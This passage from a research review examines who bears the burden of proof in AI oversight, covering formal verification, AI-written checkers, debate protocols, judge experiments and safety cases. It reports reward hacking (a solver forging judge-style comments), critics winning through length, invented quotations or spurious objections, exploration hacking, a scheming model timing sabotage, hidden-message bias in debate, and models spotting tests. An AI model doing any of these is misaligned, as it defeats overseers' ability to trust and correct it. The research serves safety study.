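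The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. They apply to 239 specific test programs on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux.

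### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the specification that somebody wrote. A library that never crashes may still compute the wrong answer.

Some specifications contain very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which an AI writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a set of short coding tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal claim about their result, and only 1.9% contained one that referred to a separately defined specification. The researchers blame the way people report such results more than the method, whose example prompt contained no such claim either. They note that a claim can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification.

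Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own method, which requires every program to refer to its specification. Between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires a non-negative result. A program that always returns 0 meets the specification but gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

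People find specifications hard to get right too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. Its creators had accepted all of them.

A proof also relies on software that nobody has proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in the programming language Lean. The blogger kirancodes had Claude attack the library, and 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but did find one in the runtime software that every Lean program depends on. A 156-byte file could also crash the part of the library that reads archives, which the agents had never verified. Both bugs were outside what the proofs covered, so they did not show any of the proofs to be wrong.

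For the branch deletion, an agent could prove that its command deletes only merged branches that are more than a year old, but not that the user wanted this, because the user never specified it. Someone would first have to turn "clean up old branches" into a precise rule, which would take most of the effort. Checking is easy when the overseer can state exactly what it wants, as the kernel's designer could, but most requests to an AI aren't that precise.

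Checking can even be harder than building. Some alignment researchers argue that an auditor who tests a finished model for deception faces a capable opponent that may be trying to pass, while a developer who prevents deception during training may not face one. If they are right, the best evidence may be about how the developer trained the model. The developer has that evidence, which is a reason to put the burden on the developer even where checking is hard.

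### Checkers that reject everything

If no checker exists for a task, an overseer can ask an AI to write one. Yin and colleagues had 19 models do this for 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a bug. Each checker was supposed to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions, which included unusual but valid ones and attempts to cheat. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones.

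Checkers that rejected every solution to their task accounted for 88% to 96% of all false rejections in the records of nine models. Such a checker looks excellent if you count only the bad solutions it catches. On tasks where an agent had to change the state of a system, the checkers written by GPT-5.6-sol let no attack through but accepted only 23% of valid solutions.

In one banking task, for example, GPT-6-astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tried to test the checker on a solution of its own, but the test failed because the model had used up its allowance for running code. The test would have missed the error anyway, because that solution didn't use the lookup. The model submitted the checker and acknowledged that it had not finished testing.

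Saltzer and Schroeder expected complaints to expose this kind of mistake quickly, but here nobody was in a position to complain. The same is true when developers use such checkers to decide which solutions to reward in training, since they may never look at the valid solutions that a checker rejects. Trying one solution known to be valid would expose a checker that rejects everything. To catch a checker that rejects only unusual solutions, the overseer needs to try several valid solutions that differ in ways the task permits.

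### The devil's proof

People who would put the burden on the overseer often start by objecting that proving a model safe means proving a negative. Lawyers call a demand for impossible proof *probatio diabolica*, or the devil's proof. A critic needs only one conversation to show that a model can help someone build a weapon, but a developer can't examine every conversation to show that it never will.

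Saltzer and Schroeder described the same problem in computer security. Testers had found ways into every general-purpose system they tried, including those whose designers had made security an important goal. Saltzer and Schroeder linked this to the "negative quality" of the requirement to prevent all unauthorized actions.

But some negatives can be proved. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries rule out a crash on any of more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> possible inputs. The proofs were possible because the researchers could precisely define an input, a crash and the computer. Nobody can define "helps someone build a weapon" that precisely. So the objection is strong against a demand to show that a model is safe in general, but much weaker against a demand to show that a specific, limited claim about it is true.

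Moving the burden to the overseer doesn't solve the problem either. The overseer needs only one bad conversation to meet its burden, but it may not find one among billions. If it doesn't, the model goes into use under default-allow.

Patent law deals with a similar difficulty in two ways. Suppose an inventor patents a manufacturing process and a rival starts selling the same product. The inventor can't see into the rival's factory to prove that the rival uses the process. A court can presume that the rival does unless the rival shows otherwise, or it can let the inventor demand the rival's records. Demanding the records leaves the burden of proof with the inventor but makes it possible to meet. The AI equivalent would be giving outside evaluators access to a model's training records, internal workings and logs.

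### When a demand for proof becomes a ban

AI safety advocates disagree about whether companies should have to prove their models safe. Some object to letting companies release a model as long as outside evaluators find nothing wrong with it. They want companies to show beyond a reasonable doubt that a model is safe, and they want a government body to review the evidence, much as the FDA does for drugs.

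Critics reply that nobody knows what such a proof would look like, so the rule would ban all AI development. If officials softened the rule, they might require thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies could afford, or proof of something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur. Others worry that strict rules would let less responsible developers get ahead of responsible ones.

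The claim that the rule amounts to a ban is mostly about the standard of proof, not who bears the burden. A company could bear the burden under a much lower standard, for example by showing that a model is more likely than not to be acceptable for a particular use. Some participants prefer the term "burden of evidence", because a team that tries hard to break a model and fails has produced evidence of safety but not proof. Advocates of the strict rule would also accept different kinds of evidence, including evidence about training. They can add that if nobody knows how to show a model is safe, delay is the right result. Whether delay is right depends on how much people would lose by waiting, which the argument about proof doesn't settle.

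The comparison with the FDA is controversial too. Some people who agree that companies should bear the burden think the agency is a bad model, because it has kept safe and effective medicines from patients. They prefer aviation, where regulators have a good reputation. Others answer that aviation regulators have an easier job, because few people complain that planes are too safe and airlines can pass the cost of safety on to passengers. The FDA is criticized both for being too strict and for being too lenient. It was blamed for taking longer than Britain to approve a Covid vaccine, and for approving an Alzheimer's drug that critics thought it should have rejected. A refusal can also cost a single company a lot of money, which gives it a strong reason to pressure the agency. AI regulators would probably face the same pressures, so the FDA is the more realistic comparison, but an AI regulator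 that copied its procedures could also repeat its mistakes.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that companies could meet without explaining how a model works inside. It points out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of what happens in their brains. Society relies instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, lawsuits and the power to take away a license.

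Konrad and colleagues would authorize an AI system for one use at a time, and only if six conditions hold. The use must be clearly defined, someone must be able to check the outputs, and someone must monitor the system after release. There must also be a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Because failing any condition rules out authorization, the burden stays on whoever wants to use the system. In fields where nobody can check the outputs, AI may advise an accountable person but may not act alone.

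The comparison with surgeons has limits, because exams are less informative if the candidate behaves differently outside them. Konrad and colleagues cite evidence that models can often recognize a test. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The proposed standard could also keep out most of the medical AI already in use. A review of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices found plans for a forward-looking study after release in only 62, and Konrad and colleagues write that the lack of such plans would block authorization under their rule.

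### Persuasion and abuse of power

A proposer that must make a case has a reason to become persuasive, whether or not it is right. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, which found that training a model with human feedback can make its wrong answers on difficult questions and programming tasks more convincing to the people who judge them.

The more persuasive an agent is, the weaker its arguments are as evidence. Suppose an agent's argument convinces the overseer for 90% of harmless branch deletions and 30% of harmful ones. The overseer is then three times as likely to be convinced when the deletion is harmless. This exceeds the factor of about two needed at a base rate of 1%, so a convinced overseer can allow the deletion. If training makes the agent more persuasive and the figures rise to 95% and 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the overseer should block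 the deletion even if it is convinced.

This is a good reason not to let a proposer meet its burden by argument alone, and some designers hide an agent's explanations from its monitor. It's a weaker reason to move the burden to the overseer, because a persuasive AI can also talk an overseer out of a justified objection. Rhetoric has no effect on a proof checker, but it may influence the person who writes the specification.

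The other danger is that the overseer abuses its power. Louisiana once put the burden of proof on people registering to vote, who had to interpret a passage of the state or federal constitution to a registrar's satisfaction. Registrars used the test to keep Black citizens from voting until the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Louisiana v. United States* (1965). An AI overseer with that much discretion could block a competitor's product or refuse to help a government's critics.

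Default-allow limits this power because the overseer must show harm before it can refuse. But an overseer that can define harm as it likes can abuse that rule too. Clear standards and a right of appeal protect proposers under either default. In proof-carrying code, the user publishes the safety rules in advance and the checker accepts any valid proof. The proposer bears the whole burden, but the overseer has almost no discretion once the rules are published.

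### Burdens that shift

The burden can shift from one side to the other. In the United States, a patent owner who suspects a rival of using a patented process must first show that this is substantially likely and that reasonable efforts to find out for certain have failed. The court then presumes that the rival used the process, and the rival has to prove that it didn't. If the matter stays unsettled, the rival loses. Each side supplies the evidence it can get most easily. This rule goes further than the one for American job-discrimination suits, where the burden of persuasion stays with the worker.

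An overseer of AI could use a rule like this in either direction, and the results depend heavily on who has to go first. Suppose the agent that wants to delete branches can produce good evidence of safety, such as a list of merged branches, for 90% of harmless deletions and 20% of harmful ones. The overseer can find a specific reason for concern, such as a colleague's recent work, in 80% of harmful deletions and 10% of harmless ones. Either test alone would block 10% of harmless deletions and allow 20% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens if one side has to answer the other, assuming the two kinds of evidence are independent.

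| Rule | Harmless deletions blocked | Harmful deletions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Either test alone | 10% | 20% |
| Overseer raises a concern first, then the agent must answer | 1% | 36% |
| Agent shows evidence of safety first, then the overseer must answer | 19% | 4% |

If the overseer must first argue that a deletion is harmful, a harmful deletion can get through in two ways, because the overseer may miss the problem or the agent may have an answer to the objection. Requiring the agent to justify the deletion first creates two ways for a harmless one to be blocked.

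Who should go first depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often deletions are harmful. Suppose again that a harmful deletion takes 200 minutes of a colleague's time and a false refusal takes one minute of the user's. If 1% of deletions are harmful, the average loss is about 0.27 minutes when the agent goes first and 0.73 when the overseer does. If only 0.1% are harmful, the average losses are 0.20 and 0.08 minutes, so the overseer should have to raise a concern before the agent has to prove anything.

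## Who wins a debate when neither side can find the flaw?

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for arguments that an overseer can't check in full. A second AI, the challenger, looks for mistakes in the proposer's argument so that the judge doesn't have to examine all of it.

Suppose the coding agent wants to delete 1,024 old branches and claims that colleagues have merged every one, but the judge has time to look up only one. The agent splits its claim into two subclaims, one for each half of the list. The challenger picks the half it thinks is false, the agent splits that half again, and after ten rounds one branch is left for the judge to look up. A challenger that knows of an unmerged branch can win by picking the half that contains it each time. If every branch has been merged, the agent wins whatever the challenger picks.

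*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares debate to Go. A single game follows only one path through a vast number of possible moves, but a game between strong players is still evidence of which moves were best.

In theory, debate lets a judge answer far harder questions than it could alone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes a proof by Irving, Christiano and Amodei that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to fairly short calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play may need unlimited computing power, which real AIs don't have.

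Real debaters may therefore fail to find a flaw. Suppose the challenger has good reason to think one branch is unmerged but doesn't know which. If an argument stands until somebody refutes it, the burden of proof is on the challenger, and the agent will probably win. If an argument fails unless the proposer establishes every part of it, the burden is on the agent, which can't meet it when the judge looks up only one branch. Every debate protocol needs a rule for this situation, and if the rule favors a dishonest debater, that debater will try to create the situation.

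### When silence counts as agreement

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2023, puts the burden on the challenger. The proposer has to write out its whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a version for judgments that vary, as when people answer the same question differently on different days. The proposer claims that the full procedure would answer "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. Each step then works as follows:

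1. The proposer states the probability that this step comes out as "yes", given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. The two AIs jointly draw a random number that neither of them controls.
3. The step comes out as "yes" if the number is no higher than the stated probability.
4. The challenger either lets the step pass or stops the debate and objects.

If the challenger objects, the judge ignores the rest of the argument, repeats the disputed step many times and compares the average result with the stated probability. The challenger wins if the difference reaches a set tolerance, and otherwise the proposer wins. If the challenger never objects, the result of the last step stands as the answer.

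The number of repetitions depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors, but not on the number of steps, so a judge can oversee an argument much too long to read. The guarantee is still theoretical, because the constants in the proof require tens of millions of repetitions even in the least sensitive case.

A challenger can meet this burden because the proposer has written out the whole argument. The challenger can repeat each step with a realistic amount of computing and will find any step that is wrong by enough to matter. The drawback is how much the proposer has to write. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that an AI writing a large pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism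 in advance.

Recursive debate avoids most of that work. In their example, a reviewing AI claims that one function in the pull request returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding AI traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge can settle the debate by checking which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the code.

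### Flaws that nobody can locate

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that experiments with human debaters had revealed a serious problem with recursive debate. A dishonest debater could split an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody could tell which one was false. They called the result an obfuscated argument.

Suppose, for example, that the proposer claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that the claim is false but doesn't reveal the factors. The proposer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The challenger knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but it can't tell which one without finding a factor, and that could take years. If it guesses, it has to guess correctly hundreds of times in a row as the proposer keeps dividing the ranges.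 The proposer doesn't know the factors either, but it wins with a claim that both sides know is false, because the challenger has to point to the flaw.

If a quick test could show whether an argument is flawed, the judge could run it and ignore the debate. Most complicated arguments have no such test, so the judge sees only that the challenger can't identify a flaw.

Simply moving the burden to the proposer creates the opposite problem. Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent subclaims, each with a 0.99 probability of being true. The probability that they are all true is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37, so the argument probably fails somewhere. A challenger who has to name a false subclaim will almost always be wrong, since any one is 99% likely to be true. But a challenger who could win just by saying that there is probably a mistake somewhere could defeat any long argument, even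 a sound one.

### Making the proposer find the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, lets the challenger express this kind of general doubt, but only as probabilities. The proposer, now called the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The challenger, now called the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, and say in advance whether it is too high or too low.

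The prover starts the debate by answering yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no at random using that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer. In each round, the prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator then gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random and works out whether it would make the current claim true. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference, and if it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount. This penalizes an estimator whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

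The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round. At the end, a human judges the last subclaim, and the prover gains or loses the difference between the judgment (1 for true, 0 for false) and the estimator's probability. Rewards grow each round so that an honest prover can recover all its earlier losses once the estimator's error is exposed.

Suppose that exactly one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.99. If the prover picks one at random and says that 0.99 is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so its average gain is zero. The same is true if it says "too high". A flaw that neither side can locate therefore no longer helps the prover, and the estimator wins.

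In the pull-request example, reviewers often can't find a bug by reading code, but they can usually tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. The prover has to supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if the estimator has some doubt about each one. If the code fails in a way that neither AI can find, the estimator gives the prover's claims low probabilities, and the prover can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

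Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the prover's reward. The results involve *d*, the number of times the debate splits a claim, and *ρ*, a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims.

- **Completeness:** If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is no more sensitive than *ρ*, it can earn an average of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> against any estimator.
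- **Soundness:** For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to about *c*/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *c* is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more.

A prover that is right 80% of the time can therefore earn at most about 80% of the reward that an always-correct prover is guaranteed, so training should push it toward correct answers. Soundness holds even if the argument is very sensitive or full of subclaims that nobody can answer.

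These results have three limitations. Soundness holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular one wrong. The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists but not that training will find one. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so a prover with 100 subclaims would have to introduce them over several rounds.

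### True arguments that lose

Completeness applies only to stable arguments. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, regardless of how the errors depend on one another.

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, would have to be wrong. If errors fall evenly on the favorable studies, each must have at least a 25% chance of being wrong before the majority can be certain to change, so the argument is 4-stable. An argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims is much more fragile. A 1% chance of error in each is enough to make the conclusion certainly false if exactly one is wrong every time, so *ρ* is 100.

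The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, which depend on how other subclaims turn out. The corrected version of July 2026 uses marginal probabilities, meaning each subclaim's overall chance of being true. The new condition is demanding because the same marginal probabilities can leave a conclusion likely or unlikely. If 100 subclaims each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is 0.37 if they are independent, 0 if there is always exactly one false subclaim, and 0.99 if they are always either all true or all false.

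An estimator can use this gap to defeat a true argument. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, the prover knows it, and the designers have set the rewards for *ρ* = 4 with one split. Against an honest estimator, the prover earns 1/4<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0625. A dishonest estimator instead claims that exactly one subclaim is false, that each is equally likely to be the false one, and that the conclusion is therefore certainly false. These claims are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check. Proving any one subclaim true earns it only 0.01, because the estimator already gave that subclaim a probability of 0.99. A prover whose argument contained one hidden flaw would earn almost the same amount, 0 on average.

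The protocol can't tell these two provers apart, so it rejects both. It makes some false refusals in order to avoid missed harms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust an argument that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right. That distrust is reasonable for scientific evidence, where studies support each other, but it's more of a problem for software, where one wrong line can break a program, and for mathematics, where one wrong step ruins a proof. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

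*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proposer says which of its subclaims are true. The challenger can win immediately by showing that the argument is more sensitive than the rules allow. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using calculated probabilities, and the debate continues there.

Suppose a proposer claims that two-thirds of 99 published papers support its conclusion, when most do not. Then checking a random paper from those it listed as supporting will expose a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. If the proposer claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support it, a single error could change the result, and the challenger can object to the argument for that reason without checking any paper.

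With a sensitivity limit of 4 and five rounds, random picks lead to a false statement at least once in 1,024 debates on average. Judges therefore need to hear several thousand debates to be fairly sure of catching a lie, whereas checking every branch of the argument would mean judging about 9.5 billion final subclaims. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer queries if it treats human judgment as a black box, making no assumptions about how the answers to different questions are related. Under that condition, sensitive arguments will take many queries to judge however the debate is designed.

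### Experiments with judges

Most experiments have used much simpler debates than these. Two debaters defend opposite answers for a few rounds, and a judge picks one of the answers. Neither side bears a burden of proof, because the judge starts from two equal options and has to choose.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked people to debate hard questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that was right half the time. After debates, 46% of the judges' mistakes happened because the debater defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human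 debaters, debate did no better than a single adviser.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and others used language models for the same kind of task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges became less accurate with stronger advisers, because they agreed with them more often, but more accurate when stronger models debated. However, a judge who can't read the story may benefit from debate just because the debaters quote it. Another 2024 experiment, by Zachary Kenton and others, mostly let judges see the same information as the debaters, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

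*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs by having them judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs more (15.2%) than skeptics (4.7%), who presumably had more to correct.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% that people would get by guessing. A single adviser made no significant difference. Groups that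 took a weighted vote did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among AI judges given no instruction to hold a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. When similar AI judges discussed a case as a group, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong answer did.

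*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a format closer to the burden-of-proof question. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model decides whether it is correct. The paper compared this with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed. The table shows the change in a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, and how often judges did their own checking in the cases they got right.

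| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
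| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no difference. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge often summarized what the critic said instead of checking it. This explanation is plausible but not certain, since there were only five pairs. One of the gains also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

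### Training AIs to debate

A judge's accuracy in a single debate doesn't show what happens when AIs are trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge and without using the true answers. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost.

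Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

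The critic also learned other ways to win. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favored long answers. With a weakened judge, it made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They limited critics to 150 words or fewer, but this also makes a subtle error harder to explain.

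Similar work by Wells and others in 2026 found that debate training made solutions more accurate but taught critics to win with spurious criticism. Such critics can also make it unfair to put the burden of proof on the proposer, because a correct solution may lose to an invented flaw. A judge can limit this problem by checking specific criticisms, as the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest, but only if the judge is able to check them.

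### Honest debaters with hidden aims

Even a debater that wins honestly can influence the judge's views on matters outside the debate. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The proposer can prove that it is by choosing true evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also forms a view on who is to blame.

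They analyze this in doubly-efficient debate. The proposer raises or lowers each stated probability slightly, depending on a hidden message. An honest challenger has no grounds to object, because each number is within the tolerance. If the bias is *Δ* and there are *T* steps, the information that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to *Δ*<sup>2</sup>*T*, until it is a fixed share of the message. In the least sensitive case, the largest bias their theorem allows is 1/2,400, so *Δ*<sup>2</sup>*T* reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. Tiny biases are therefore mainly a concern in very long debates, but the bridge example needs only a few pieces of evidence.

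As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the challenger object to the average of the last *W* steps as well as to a single step. A steady bias is easier to detect in an average, so the judge can catch much smaller biases. A proposer that makes true claims without bias still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose bias is large enough to show up in the average wins less than 1%. However, the judge has to check many more steps. The remedy also doesn't stop a debater from misleading the judge with a selection of true evidence, because the challenger can only object by showing that a statement is false.

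### What debate training would have to show

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, asked what a developer would have to prove to rely on debate. They sketched a safety case for a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. It works in a data center with no outside connection, sends back a paper after about 12 hours, and starts afresh each time. The developer would have to support four claims, and Buhl and colleagues say current techniques are not good enough to make the argument strong.

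The developer must show that training has taught the AI to debate about as well as it can. The main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A challenger might never use a good counterargument, to keep humans from learning of it. If silence counts as agreement, the proposer's false claim would stand. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this, such as training the challenger further against a fixed proposer to see whether the proposer starts to lose, but they don't know how to rule it out.

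The developer must also show that the best way to win is to give correct answers. This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate for this before the correction to its theorem. It also requires human judges without large systematic errors. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, but debaters can exploit a shared bias, as Gemini's critic did with its judge's preference for length. Stability is needed for the system to be useful, though instability should lead to rejected answers rather than false ones. Some knowledge, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is promising, may not break down into subclaims.

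The third claim is that the AI will stay honest once it is in use. A model might behave well only while it is being trained, so in the sketch, training continues during use, with debates about the AI's answers and actions.

Finally, the developer must show that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions per paper, and 0.1% of its actions are bad. If the bad actions are independent and sabotage requires ten, the chance of sabotage in any one paper is about one in nine million. If sabotage requires three, the chance is about 8%. But a scheming AI could save its bad actions for when they matter. It could behave perfectly for 99 papers and take 100 bad actions in the next one, and its average error rate would be the same. To make this harder, Buhl and colleagues would reset the data center after each paper, and would use a paper only if it survived several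 separate debates about whether it was true. They limit the whole argument to uses where a few bad actions can do little damage.

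## What must a developer prove before a model is used, and what follows if the proof fails?

Before a major decision such as releasing a model, a developer writes a safety case, an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where companies once showed they were safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without thinking hard about whether its system was safe. With a safety case, the company has to answer that question itself, and the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the company gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

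### How a safety case works

Suppose a company wants its coding agent to delete old branches from a shared server without asking anyone. The company claims the agent will permanently destroy unfinished work at most once in 10,000 deletions. The claim applies only to this version of the agent, on this server, for the next six months. The company argues that work is lost only if the agent deletes a branch with unfinished work, which happens at most once in 100 deletions, and the backup then fails, which happens at most once in 100 attempts to restore a branch. Its evidence is 300 test deletions without a mistake and 300 test restorations without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, each set of tests supports a limit of about 1%.

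If this argument is right, the company can support its claim with far fewer than the roughly 30,000 clean deletions it would otherwise need.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a step in an argument. Some defeaters contradict the claim itself, such as a colleague's report that the agent destroyed a week of work last month. Others discredit the evidence, such as a finding that every test server had unusually tidy branch names. Still others break the link between the evidence and the claim. Suppose the agent, after deleting branches, empties old backups to save space. Both sets of test results remain accurate, but the two failures now happen together, so the agent may destroy work once in 100 deletions, a hundred times as often as the company claimed.

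A critic who finds a defeater doesn't have to prove the agent is dangerous. The company has to respond with new evidence, a narrower claim or a change to the system, such as backups the agent can't access. It can also accept the doubt as a residual risk, but then it should estimate that risk and get the decision-maker's approval. An unanswered defeater counts against the company, which bears the burden of persuasion throughout.

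For catastrophic risks, a developer has to rely even more on argument than on operating experience. Buhl and colleagues sketch a possible objective under which a frontier model (one of the most capable available) would have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting this by experience alone would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Their sketch relies instead on an inability argument, which holds that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. A developer can test for dangerous abilities before release, but it still has to show that it tested for the right ones.

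Safety cases can fail because their authors already believe the conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Its authors had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they left open about 40% of the hazards they had listed. They had the burden of proof in theory, but nobody held them to it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

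### Opposite conclusions from the same tests

A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities and release it if none turn up. This approach is default-allow, whereas a safety case is default-deny because the developer must also explain why the tests are good enough.

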